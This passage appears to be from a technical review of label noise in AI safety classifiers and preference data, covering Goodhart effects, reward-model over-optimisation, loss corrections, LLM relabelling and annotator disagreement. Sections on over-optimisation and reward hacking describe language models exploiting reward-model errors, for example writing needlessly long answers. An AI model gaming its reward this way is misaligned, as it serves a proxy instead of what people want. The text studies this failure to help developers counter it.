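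El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that a measure can correlate strongly with the goal and still become counterproductive when it is used to select items. In unfavourable cases, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 may become counterproductive once the developer keeps less than about half of the items. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is around 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Other cases allow much stronger selection. In one of their calculations, where both the goal and the error followed power laws, the harm appeared only when selection kept about one item in four million.

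The rows with a bounded goal seem closest to safety classification, since a reply can't be safer than completely safe. Converting the classifier's output to a probability between 0 and 1 gives no protection, because it doesn't change how the replies rank. Whether the errors of real safety classifiers have heavy tails is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

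The assumption that errors are independent of the goal is doubtful for safety labels, because annotators and classifiers make their worst mistakes on disguised requests, which are mostly harmful. If nine in ten of the oddly phrased replies in the example were unsafe, only 10% of the top 0.1% would be safe, and the developer would do far better to pick replies at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, in theory, the result can be arbitrarily bad. They construct a case in which the worst items have the heaviest error tails. The error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, yet stricter selection drives the expected goal towards minus infinity.

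Majka and El-Mhamdi study two kinds of dependence between the goal and the error in more detail. In the first, the two are normally distributed and correlated, and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then rises without limit as selection gets stricter. They call this "benign" because the correlation between measure and goal disappears without lowering the goal. In the second, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is low. The expected goal then falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, because an extreme error is then stronger evidence of a very low goal. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that the thickness of the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm optimisation does.

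### Over-optimising a reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when developers optimise a language model against a learned score. The score comes from a reward model, a preference model that developers use to train a language model or filter its replies.

Measuring the true goal throughout optimisation would have required very many human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave its replies.

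They tried two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning updates the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the distribution of replies had moved from the original with a quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

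- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that d, α/β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The regressional form can't produce a peak, because under its assumptions the goal always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal form, in which optimisation produces replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. In other experiments, they saw models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model didn't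 over-optimise more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

The gold model always marked the reply it scored higher as preferred, so every label matched the goal exactly, but over-optimisation still happened. Correct labels on the training pairs don't make the proxy correct on the strange replies that optimisation finds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the study also leaves out a second problem. Human labels can differ from what people want, for example because a reply only looks helpful.

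Developers often penalise KL divergence to keep the language model close to the original. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty may also be less effective when the reward has a heavy tail. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, earlier work proved that in this case some model always exists with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward, though training may not find it.

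Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. If the developer retrains the reward model k times at equal distances, the predicted gold score rises by βd log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the researchers didn't test it. Fresh labels would reduce only the part of the loss that β describes, so the regressional shortfall would remain.

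In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same rise and fall in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They knew the true reward and blended it with a random second reward to make proxies of varying quality. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward fell at some point as the agent optimised the proxy harder. In the rest, the agent may still have done worse than one trained on the true reward. The 19.3% depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it doesn't estimate the risk for language models.

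Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. Every possible strategy corresponds to a point in a many-sided shape, and optimisation moves the agent along the surface in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. At first, this direction usually also raises the true reward. When the agent reaches an edge, it has to turn, and the new direction can lower the true reward. They derive a rule for stopping before this can happen, which works if the developer can put a limit on how much the two rewards differ. The rule sometimes stops training that would still have helped.

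### Noise in preference data

Human preferences are noisier than a gold model's labels, but estimates of how noisy vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five datasets as the share of items flagged by Cleanlab, a software library that implements confident learning.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Items | Flagged |
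|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Nobody checked the flags by hand, and the paper doesn't specify which classifier they were based on. This matters because confident learning flags labels that the classifier fails to predict, whatever the reason. If the classifier's predictions were unrelated to the labels, the method would flag about half of a balanced dataset, which is close to the 47.77% flagged in SHP.

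The two highest figures may come from the format of the data. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two replies people preferred, while Pan and colleagues' reward models score each reply separately. If Pan and colleagues labelled every preferred reply "good" and every other reply "bad", a decent reply that lost to an excellent one would count as bad. A classifier that saw only the decent reply would probably rate it good, and Cleanlab would then flag the label even though the original comparison was correct.

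The three earlier audits of PKU-SafeRLHF examined different labels and gave very different results. Pan and colleagues checked ratings of harm severity. Zhu and colleagues checked safe-or-unsafe labels for single replies and flagged three times as large a share as Pan and colleagues did. Kumar and colleagues checked choices between two replies and considered most of them wrong. A noise rate for a dataset therefore means little unless the label and the audit method are also reported.

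Pan and colleagues treated the three datasets with low estimates as clean, flipped some of the training labels, and compared ways of training a reward model on the result. Their method, which ignores labels that conflict with those of similar texts, made the most accurate predictions by most of their measures. To see whether this helped a chatbot, they trained two language models against different reward models and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the replies to jailbreak prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe replies rose from 72.7% with an ordinary reward model to 74.5% with theirs on one benchmark, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a harder one.

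The researchers attribute the ordinary reward model's lower results to "reward hacking", in which the language model exploits the reward model's mistakes. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they report safety only at the end of training, which lasted just 20 steps to avoid over-optimisation. A less accurate reward model could have given worse guidance from the start. To show reward hacking, they would have to find that safety fell while the reward kept rising.

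It is also unclear whether noisy labels make over-optimisation begin sooner. Gao and colleagues briefly tried drawing the gold model's labels at random instead of always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred, but found the results noisier and dropped the idea. A developer could repeat their experiment with three sets of labels and compare when the gold score peaks for each. The first set would be the gold model's own labels, the second would have 20% of those labels flipped at random, and the third would have 20% flipped only on one kind of reply, such as harmful instructions written as fiction.

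## Correcting for wrong labels in training

A developer who knows how often annotators make mistakes can use those error rates in training. In the earlier example, annotators miss 30% of unsafe items and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, so a classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy learns to give a certainly unsafe text a score of only 0.70. Instead of lowering the cut-off to compensate, the developer can change the loss so that the classifier learns to give that text a score of 1.

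### Forward and backward correction

Forward correction applies the annotators' error rates to the classifier's output before comparing it with the label. If p is the classifier's probability that a text is unsafe, the transition matrix gives the probability that an annotator records it as unsafe:

p̃ = 0.70p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.65p + 0.05

Training then minimises cross-entropy on p̃ instead of p. The loss is lowest when p̃ equals the share of such texts recorded as unsafe, which is 0.65u + 0.05, where u is the true probability that such a text is unsafe. The loss is therefore lowest when p equals u.

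The correction also limits the loss from a single label. If the classifier is certain that a text is safe but the label is "unsafe", ordinary cross-entropy is infinite, while the corrected loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. If the classifier is certain that a text is unsafe but the label is "safe", the corrected loss is −log 0.30, or about 1.2. This loss is lower because annotators label harmful text "safe" more often than they label harmless text "unsafe", so a "safe" label is weaker evidence that the classifier is wrong.

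Backward correction leaves the output alone and changes what each label costs. Let L₁ = −log p be the loss if the text is unsafe and L₀ = −log(1 − p) the loss if it is safe. The developer needs costs C₁ and C₀, for items recorded as unsafe and safe, that average out to the right loss:

- for an unsafe text, 0.70 C₁ + 0.30 C₀ = L₁
- for a safe text, 0.05 C₁ + 0.95 C₀ = L₀

Solving the two equations gives

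C₁ = (0.95 L₁ − 0.30 L₀) / 0.65

C₀ = (0.70 L₀ − 0.05 L₁) / 0.65

For an unsafe text, the average corrected loss is 0.70C₁ + 0.30C₀. Before dividing by 0.65, the L₀ terms are −0.21 and +0.21, which cancel, and the L₁ terms are 0.665 − 0.015 = 0.65, so the division leaves L₁. For a safe text, the L₁ terms cancel and leave L₀. With enough data, training on the noisy labels with the corrected loss therefore minimises the same average loss as training on the intended labels. Natarajan and colleagues proved this for two classes in 2013, and Patrini and colleagues extended it to more classes in 2017.

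### Negative losses and high variance

The corrected losses are right on average, but individual ones can be negative. If the classifier gives an unsafe text a score of 0.9, L₁ is 0.11 and L₀ is 2.30. The corrected loss is −0.91 if the label is "unsafe" and 2.47 if it is "safe". As the score approaches 1, the corrected loss for an "unsafe" label falls without limit. When most texts occur only once, a large network can keep lowering its training loss by memorising the recorded labels, which is what the correction was meant to prevent. Forward correction doesn't have this problem, because its loss is never negative.

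The costs also vary more as the labels get worse. With miss rate a and false-flag rate b, the gap between the two costs is

C₁ − C₀ = (L₁ − L₀) / (1 − a − b)

and the variance of the cost for an unsafe text is a(1 − a) times the square of that gap. In the example, the standard deviation is about 1.5, for a loss that averages 0.11. If annotators missed 55% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 40% of safe ones, it would be about 22. The number of labels needed to average out this variation grows with its square. When a + b equals 1, the formula divides by zero, since the labels then contain no information.

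Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every text. They rescale the scores without changing their order, so a harmful request disguised as fiction can still score below a plainly worded prompt that is less likely to be harmful.

### Losses that need no noise rates

Some losses tolerate random errors without any estimate of how common they are. The simplest is mean absolute error, which costs 1 − p if the label is "unsafe" and p if it is "safe". The two costs always add up to 1. If every label has the same chance r of being wrong, the average cost for an unsafe text is

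(1 − r)(1 − p) + rp = (1 − 2r)(1 − p) + r

This is the loss on correct labels, scaled down and shifted by a constant, so the same p minimises it for any r below one half. Losses whose values for the two labels add up to a constant are called symmetric.

The protection is weaker when annotators miss harmful comments more often than they wrongly flag harmless ones. With the 30% and 5% rates, the output that minimises mean absolute error is 1 if u is above 0.69 and 0 otherwise, which is the same shifted cut-off that cross-entropy produced. The ideal output is always 0 or 1, so a site has no graded score for deciding which comments to block and which to send to a moderator.

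Classifiers trained with symmetric losses are also slow to learn hard examples. With mean absolute error, an example's gradient is its cross-entropy gradient (the gap between output and label) multiplied by the probability the classifier gives the recorded label. If an item is labelled "unsafe" and the classifier gives it a 0.05 probability of being unsafe, the gradient falls from 0.95 to 0.048. This helps if the item is a harmless comment that somebody mislabelled. But the comment "I know which school your daughter goes to" may also score 0.05 at first, and its correct label then has just as little effect. *When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues) says that mean absolute error can do worse than cross-entropy when deep networks have to learn difficult material.

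In 2018, Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, the loss (1 − sᵏ)/k, where s is the probability the classifier gives the recorded label. This loss approaches cross-entropy as k approaches 0 and equals mean absolute error when k is 1. With k at 0.5, the gradient for the comment about the school is about 0.21. The developer still has to choose k, and a higher k makes the classifier ignore more mislabelled items but learn unusual threats more slowly.

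### Anchor points and small clean sets

Loss correction depends on good estimates of the error rates a and b. If the real miss rate is 30% but the developer assumes 50%, forward correction makes the scores about 1.4 times too high. A cut-off of 0.5 then blocks texts with only about a 35% chance of being unsafe.

Developers can estimate the rates from anchor points, which are items that certainly belong to one class. If a classifier trained on the noisy labels gives explicit death threats an average score of 0.70, the estimated miss rate is 30%. Developers without a list of such items sometimes use the texts with the highest scores instead. These are likely to be the texts that annotators find easiest, so the estimate will be too low for everything else. If annotators miss 10% of plain requests for poison and 60% of disguised ones, the anchor points will mostly be plain requests and the estimate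 will be close to 10%.

Expert review of a small sample avoids this problem, but the sample may need to be larger than developers expect. If 5% of content is unsafe, 1,000 random items contain about 50 unsafe ones. If experts find that 15 of those were labeled "safe", the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 43%. Reviewing only the items labeled "safe" saves little work, because only about 1.6% of them are unsafe. Expert review also lets the developer sample disguised prompts separately and estimate their miss rate directly.

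### Estimating error rates from agreement

Bucarelli and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon, need neither anchor points nor expert labels. Their 2026 study estimates the transition matrix from how often annotators agree. It assumes that:

- all annotators have the same transition matrix, and make mistakes independently once the true class is fixed;
- they are right more than half the time on every class;
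- they mistake class A for class B as often as B for A;
- the developer knows how common each class is, and any classes that annotators confuse are equally common.

Let T be the transition matrix, D a diagonal matrix of the class frequencies, and M a table of how often two annotators give each pair of labels. Under these assumptions, M = TDT. The developer can count M and knows D, so T can be recovered by rescaling M and taking a matrix square root. With two equally common classes and an error rate r, two annotators disagree on 2r(1 − r) of items, so 32% disagreement implies an error rate of 20%. For two such classes, Cohen's kappa alone is enough:

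r = (1 − √κ) / 2

The students who relabelled difficult WildGuardMix prompts had a kappa of 0.55. If the assumptions held for them, each student mislabelled about 13% of the prompts.

Bucarelli and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated matrix shrinks with the square root of the number of items. They also derive a limit on how much worse a classifier trained with backward correction can be than the best available one. Unlike earlier guarantees, this limit depends on quantities that the developer can estimate from the noisy data. It gets looser as annotator agreement falls towards chance.

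However, these assumptions rarely fit safety data. With two classes, they require equal error rates in both directions and as many unsafe items as safe ones, so they don't hold in the 30% and 5% example. The annotators in the section on agreement catch 90% of unsafe comments and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. When 5% of comments are unsafe, their kappa is 0.41 and the formula gives an error rate of 18%, but they actually mislabel about 5% of comments. A developer who has the individual votes could instead use the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rate for each class.

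In their experiments, Bucarelli and colleagues used the estimated matrix to calculate the probability of each class given the votes, and trained on those probabilities with cross-entropy rather than the backward loss that the proof covers. On photographs with three human labels each, accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 73.6% for majority vote. On English tweets by politicians, it was 84.0% compared with 83.3%, which is well within the variation between runs. The gain was larger on photographs of recyclable objects (73.6% compared with 68.2%), but the researchers had generated the annotators' mistakes for that dataset.

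### Dropping suspicious examples

A developer can also drop the items with the highest losses early in training, or give them less weight. Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, so mislabelled items tend to have the highest losses at that stage. Some methods rank items by margin instead, which is the model's score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. With two classes, margin and loss give the same ranking at any one moment. Averaging the margin over the whole of training is more informative, because an item that the network fits only at the end keeps a low average even after the network has memorised it.

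A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its own mistakes. If it learns early on to misclassify veiled threats as harmless, it drops the examples that would correct it. Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two networks with different random starting weights. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The share they leave out starts at zero and rises to the estimated noise rate. This helps as long as the two networks make different mistakes, but both will probably often misclassify veiled threats.

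Dropping the items with the highest loss can remove most of a rare class. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 comments are unsafe, and annotators mislabel 30% of the unsafe comments and 5% of the safe ones. They mislabel 6,250 comments in total and record 8,250 as unsafe. A classifier trained on these labels gives most comments a low probability of being unsafe, so the comments recorded as unsafe have the highest losses. If the developer drops the 6,250 items with the highest loss, most of the comments recorded as unsafe could disappear, including many with correct labels. Ranking items by loss within each recorded class prevents this.

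### Relabelling with a stronger model

Relabelling keeps hard examples in the training data. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe a guardrail for toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). They found that many labels in the public datasets they had collected seemed to depend on keywords and ignore context, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write out its reasoning about each item and propose a label. They then checked samples of the proposed changes by hand.

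Gemini's labels differed from 20.9% of the 48,218 original text labels, and 97% of those changes were from unsafe to safe (9,738, compared with 341 from safe to unsafe). If the published class totals describe the dataset after relabelling, Gemini changed about a third of the text labels that were originally "unsafe". Its labels also differed from 20.3% of the original image labels, but the researchers kept every image originally labelled unsafe as unsafe, so at most 8% of image labels changed.

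This one-sided result would be expected if keyword tagging had flagged harmless text, but a lenient relabelling model would also produce it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, mostly erred on the lenient side in Kumar and colleagues' check. A blind review of a few hundred overturned labels, mixed with labels that Gemini had kept, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Protect's benchmark results don't show whether Gemini's relabelling of the training data improved the classifier. The totals imply that Gemini also relabelled the test items, which would favour a classifier that had learned Gemini's judgements. On toxic text, Protect's F1 for violations was 82.7, compared with 68.7 for WildGuard, which wasn't trained on Gemini's labels. Avinash and colleagues compared Protect with other guardrails, but a fairer test of the relabelling would have compared it with a copy trained on the original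 labels, using test items labelled by people.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, used a more cautious procedure on 1.92 million items from existing safety datasets. The language model GLM-5.1 labelled each item as safe, unsafe or borderline. What happened next depended on whether its label matched the original:

1. If the labels matched, the item stayed in the dataset without further checks.
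2. If they differed, GLM-5.1 judged the item three more times. When all three runs supported the new label, the item went to experts, who either confirmed the change or removed the item.
3. When the three runs disagreed, the item got the label "borderline".

About 1.12 million items (58%) remained. The only reason the paper gives for removing items is expert rejection, but experts can hardly have rejected nearly 800,000 items one by one, so there were probably other filters. After the researchers balanced the classes, 5.5% of the final 811,897 items were borderline.

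With a borderline class, not every unclear item has to be labeled safe or unsafe. But three runs of one model measure how consistent that model is, and it can give the same answer three times about a comment that divides people evenly. The procedure also misses any error that the model shares with the original annotators. Suppose annotators marked 600 disguised harmful requests safe, and GLM-5.1 also labels 300 of them safe. Those 300 wrong labels then stay in the dataset without expert review.

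The finished guardrail averaged an F1 of 0.878 across 17 benchmarks on prompts and responses, compared with 0.858 for a Qwen3Guard model twice its size. Most of that lead came from later training steps. The simplest version, trained on the new dataset without those steps, scored 0.851, about the same as the Qwen3Guard model of equal size (0.848). Liu and colleagues did not test the relabelling separately, so its contribution is unknown.

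### Two models applying one policy

A relabelling model also applies its own interpretation of the policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) divided the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky into 177 rules, gave it to several models, and had each model label 4,000 posts. Relabelling a dataset requires the same judgement as this moderation task.

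Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, usually chose the same label. When they differed, Gemma 4 tended to label crude posts "rude" where Qwen3.5 labeled them safe. Gemma 4 cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 cited an exception for crude language that isn't aimed at anyone. The rank correlation between how often the two models cited each rule was 0.82 on posts where their labels matched and 0.58 on posts where they didn't.

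Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models mostly interpret the policy differently rather than just varying at random. The citations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the models chose their labels first and justified them afterwards. A model that has just called a post rude will cite the rule on rudeness. The consistent direction of the disagreements is stronger evidence.

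Two of the researchers independently judged the disputed posts and often disagreed about which model's decision was better (kappa = 0.27). On posts that one model labeled rude and the other safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. Relabeling a dataset with Gemma 4 will probably make the next classifier stricter about crude language than relabeling it with Qwen3.5 would, and there may be no agreed answer to show that either model is wrong.

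The choice of model also affects how much content gets labelled "unsafe". On 1,000 random posts, of which the researchers judged 2.7% unsafe, the published precision and recall imply that Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged about 3% and GPT-5.6 Terra about 5%. More detailed instructions roughly halved the models' flagging rates and brought them closer to the researchers' rate. A developer who uses a model for relabelling should therefore give it the full policy, including the exceptions. A general-purpose model may also work better than an existing guardrail. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts when given Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it is based on.

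### Flipped preferences

The backward correction also works for comparisons between replies. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. Let m be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one, multiplied by a constant. With σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), the ordinary DPO loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). If annotators' choices are reversed with probability ε, the loss for robust DPO is

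[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the formula for C₁ with both error rates equal to ε, and it has the same drawbacks. The loss falls without limit as m grows, and its variance increases as ε approaches one half. The developer also has to know ε. Estimates for HH-RLHF range from about 25% to 39%, so the divisor could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.22. The lower estimate comes from work that *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites, and the higher one is the share that Pan and colleagues flagged.

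Robust DPO assumes that flips are equally likely whichever reply is better. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption matters less than it might seem, because swapping the two replies and reversing the label doesn't change the loss. Suppose the first reply is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of those correctly but reverse half of the others. The paper proves that this is equivalent to random flips at a rate of 10%.

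They then replace DPO's loss with a symmetric one, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate. They prove that, with enough data, the trained model still ranks replies in the right order, which is sufficient to improve on the original model. The proof requires every flip rate to be below one half. Their example of a biased annotator, who always prefers GPT-4's replies to an older model's, breaks that condition. This annotator reverses every comparison in which the older model did better.

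A robust loss may not always be necessary. Im and Li studied ordinary DPO and two similar methods with randomly flipped labels. They modelled the training examples as two clusters in the model's internal representation, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error stays near zero until the flip rate ε nears one half. If they overlap, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

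Im and Li tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on statements about two behaviours. For willingness to make "acausal" trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate), the clusters were well separated and accuracy held up even with many flipped labels. For desire to remove safety precautions, the clusters were closer together and accuracy fell with far fewer flipped labels. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and using a robust method only if it is small, but they did not test whether robust losses do better in that case.

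### Which remedy for which errors

The right remedy depends on where the wrong labels are, which a developer usually learns by having people reread a sample.

| Pattern of wrong labels | Suitable remedy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips, equally common in both classes | Early stopping or a symmetric loss | Enough data to make up for the weaker signal |
| More missed harms than false flags, at similar rates for all texts | Forward correction or a lower cut-off | Estimates of both error rates |
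| Isolated mistakes on otherwise easy texts | Rereading or dropping high-loss items within each class | A rough noise rate |
| Many mistakes on one kind of text, such as disguised requests | Relabelling that kind of text | Reviewers or a model that can recognise the disguise |
| Reversed comparisons between clearly different replies | Possibly none | A check on how well the model separates them |

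None of these methods can repair a mistake that every annotator makes if it uses only the dataset. For example, every annotator might mark comments containing a certain phrase as safe, which is right if the phrase is harmless but wrong if it is a coded slur. The labels, the annotators' agreement and the loss on every item are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only this information must produce the same classifier, which will be wrong in one of them. In the correction formulas, a slur that everyone misses has a miss rate of 1 and a false-flag rate of 0, so 1 − a − b is zero and the correction is undefined.

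The missing fact must come from some source, such as a reader who knows the phrase, a moderator who saw what those comments led to, or a model whose training text happened to explain it.

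## Training on the disagreement instead of removing it

The corrections in the previous section all try to recover one right label for each item. The comment about who should be allowed to vote, which three of five annotators marked toxic, may not have one. Perspectivism is the view that developers should train the classifier on every annotator's label in such cases.

### The case for perspectivism

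Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue for this view roughly as follows:

1. Better procedures do not eliminate disagreement. In one study they cite, clinicians disagreed on more than half of the cases when identifying Parkinson's disease, and group deliberation did not fully settle them.
2. A dissenting label need not be wrong, because one text can support several readings.
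3. The majority label can represent the annotators badly. When 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, none of them matched the majority on more than 89%.
4. A model trained on majority labels presents one group's opinion as neutral advice and repeats it to a great many users.
5. The individual votes contain useful information, such as which items are borderline, and some experiments found that models trained on them predict better.

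The third premise is weaker than it looks. If each of the 13 experts were independently right on 85% of the images, hardly any would match the majority more than 89% of the time, yet the majority would be right on 99.9% of images. Low agreement with the majority is a problem only if the dissenters had good reason to disagree, so the third premise depends on the second, which is more plausible for insults than for X-rays.

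Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak and strong versions of their position, perspectivism. In the weak version, developers collect many opinions but may combine them into one label afterwards. In the strong version, they keep all the labels through training and testing.

One objection to the strong version is that it also keeps plain mistakes. Suppose annotators independently mislabel 10% of clear cases. A majority vote of five is then wrong on fewer than 1% of them. A classifier trained on the individual votes, however, learns to score clearly harmless comments at 0.1 and clear threats at 0.9, which matters to any site that acts on very high or very low scores.

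Cabitza and colleagues accept that some dissent comes from inattention or negligence, and they list separating it from real differences of opinion as an open problem. Majority voting can't separate them either, since it discards every minority vote whatever the reason for it. Their recommendations partly address the problem by having developers record how they screened annotators, ask them how confident they are, let them answer "none of these", and collect at least 12 labels per item when there are two classes. Screening can catch careless annotators, but these steps don't resolve a misunderstanding that many annotators share. Collecting 12 labels per item is also expensive, since it is more than three times the average in the larger BeaverTails release.

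### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep the votes is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each class. For the voting comment the soft label is 0.6, and the cross-entropy loss becomes

loss = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. An output of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.85. With the majority label "toxic", the same output would give a loss of only 0.01, so training would push the model towards certainty about a comment that divided the annotators. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that reducing the votes to a majority label forces models to express false confidence.

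Training on each vote as a separate example gives the same output, as long as every comment has the same total weight. Some developers instead minimise the KL divergence between the votes and the output. For a given comment, this differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant, so it also gives 0.6.

Majority labels keep some information about disagreement because the classifier sees many similar comments. If 60% of annotators would flag each one, the classifier learns a score of 68% from majorities of five, as in the first section, but 85% from majorities of 25. Collecting more votes therefore makes the scores less informative about how people divide if the developer takes the majority, but makes soft labels more accurate.

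### Predicting each annotator

A soft label doesn't record which annotators objected. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) kept that information by giving each annotator a separate output layer, or head. All the heads share one encoder, which turns the text into a vector. When an annotator labels a comment, training compares the label with the output of that annotator's head and adjusts only that head and the shared encoder.

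After training, each head can judge comments its annotator never saw. This could help when a site divides work by topic. In the earlier example of a strict and a lenient annotator, an ordinary classifier learned to judge the same insult differently in political and gaming posts. Given enough labels from both annotators in each topic, the strict head would learn 80% and the lenient head 20% in both topics, so their average would always be 50%. Soft labels can't do this because they don't record which annotator cast which vote.

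Each annotator's head needs many labels from that person to train well. In a model the size of BERT-base, a head that chooses among three classes has about 2,300 parameters, but an annotator may have labelled only 50 items.

Annotator embeddings need less data. Each person gets a short list of numbers, and a single network combines it with the text's vector to predict that person's label. In the simplest version, the list is one number that measures how strict the person is. Suppose the typical annotator flags a comment with probability 0.60, which is 0.4 on the logit scale. Adding a strictness of +1 raises the probability to 0.80, and adding −1 lowers it to 0.35. Longer lists can represent someone who is strict about slurs but relaxed about swearing. According to Xu and Jurgens, embeddings can handle thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few items.

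### Juries

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the developer choose whose votes count. A model first learns to predict any annotator's vote from the text, the annotator's embedding and characteristics such as gender or ethnicity. The developer then specifies the make-up of a panel, and the system fills it with annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would vote on a new comment, and combines the votes.

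In the earlier example, only the smaller of two groups considers the jokes about immigrants unsafe. The model might predict a 95% chance that a member of the smaller group will flag one of these jokes and a 5% chance that a member of the larger group will. The joke's average score from a panel of 12 would then be 0.20 if two members were from the smaller group and 0.58 if seven were. A site with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep the joke with the first panel and remove it with the second, even though the model and the text are the same.

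| Method | What the dataset must record | What happens with a new annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | The number of votes for each class | Their votes count towards the shares |
| Annotator heads | Who gave each label, with many labels per person | They have no head until they have labelled enough items |
| Annotator embeddings | Who gave each label | They need a few labels before the model can place them |
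| Jury learning | Who gave each label, and the annotators' characteristics | Their characteristics give a rough first guess |

The first guess in the last row may be very rough, because Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics added almost nothing to predictions about unseen annotators. Demographic information is also sensitive, and many datasets don't include it. A developer who wants a panel of people targeted by hate speech has to ask them to read a lot of it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) therefore calls for proper pay, content warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

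### How the methods compare

Simple methods have done well so far. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an extensive comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues (2025), in which training on soft labels or on each vote separately gave better results than more complex approaches. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that soft labels helped mostly on items where annotators disagreed. On those items, models trained on soft labels gave probabilities closer to the human votes than models trained on majority labels did. On items without disagreement, the two performed about equally well.

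These studies measure how well a model predicts the spread of votes across the whole pool of annotators, which is a different task from predicting how a particular annotator would vote. The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition scored the two tasks separately, but its datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference rather than safety.

*Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with soft labels for toxicity. Each item had six labels, three from people and three from language models. The team trained classifiers to sort toxic questions into 15 categories and to decide whether a chatbot's response was toxic. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over groups of items that share a topic and a label. The last column gives the accuracy for the lowest-scoring group.

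| Training labels | Questions | Responses | Responses, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.8 | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| One model per annotator, then a vote | 70.7 | 81.1 | 57.9 |
| Soft labels | 74.8 | 85.5 | 62.6 |
| Soft labels with learned weights | 78.4 | 89.8 | 77.8 |
| 1,000 trusted labels only | 65.3 | 85.0 | 67.1 |

Soft labels beat majority vote by six points on responses, but the one-point gain on questions is about the size of the variation between runs. Part of the larger gain may come from ties. Six annotators can split three to three on a yes-or-no judgment, and majority vote must then assign one of the two labels, while a soft label records 0.5.

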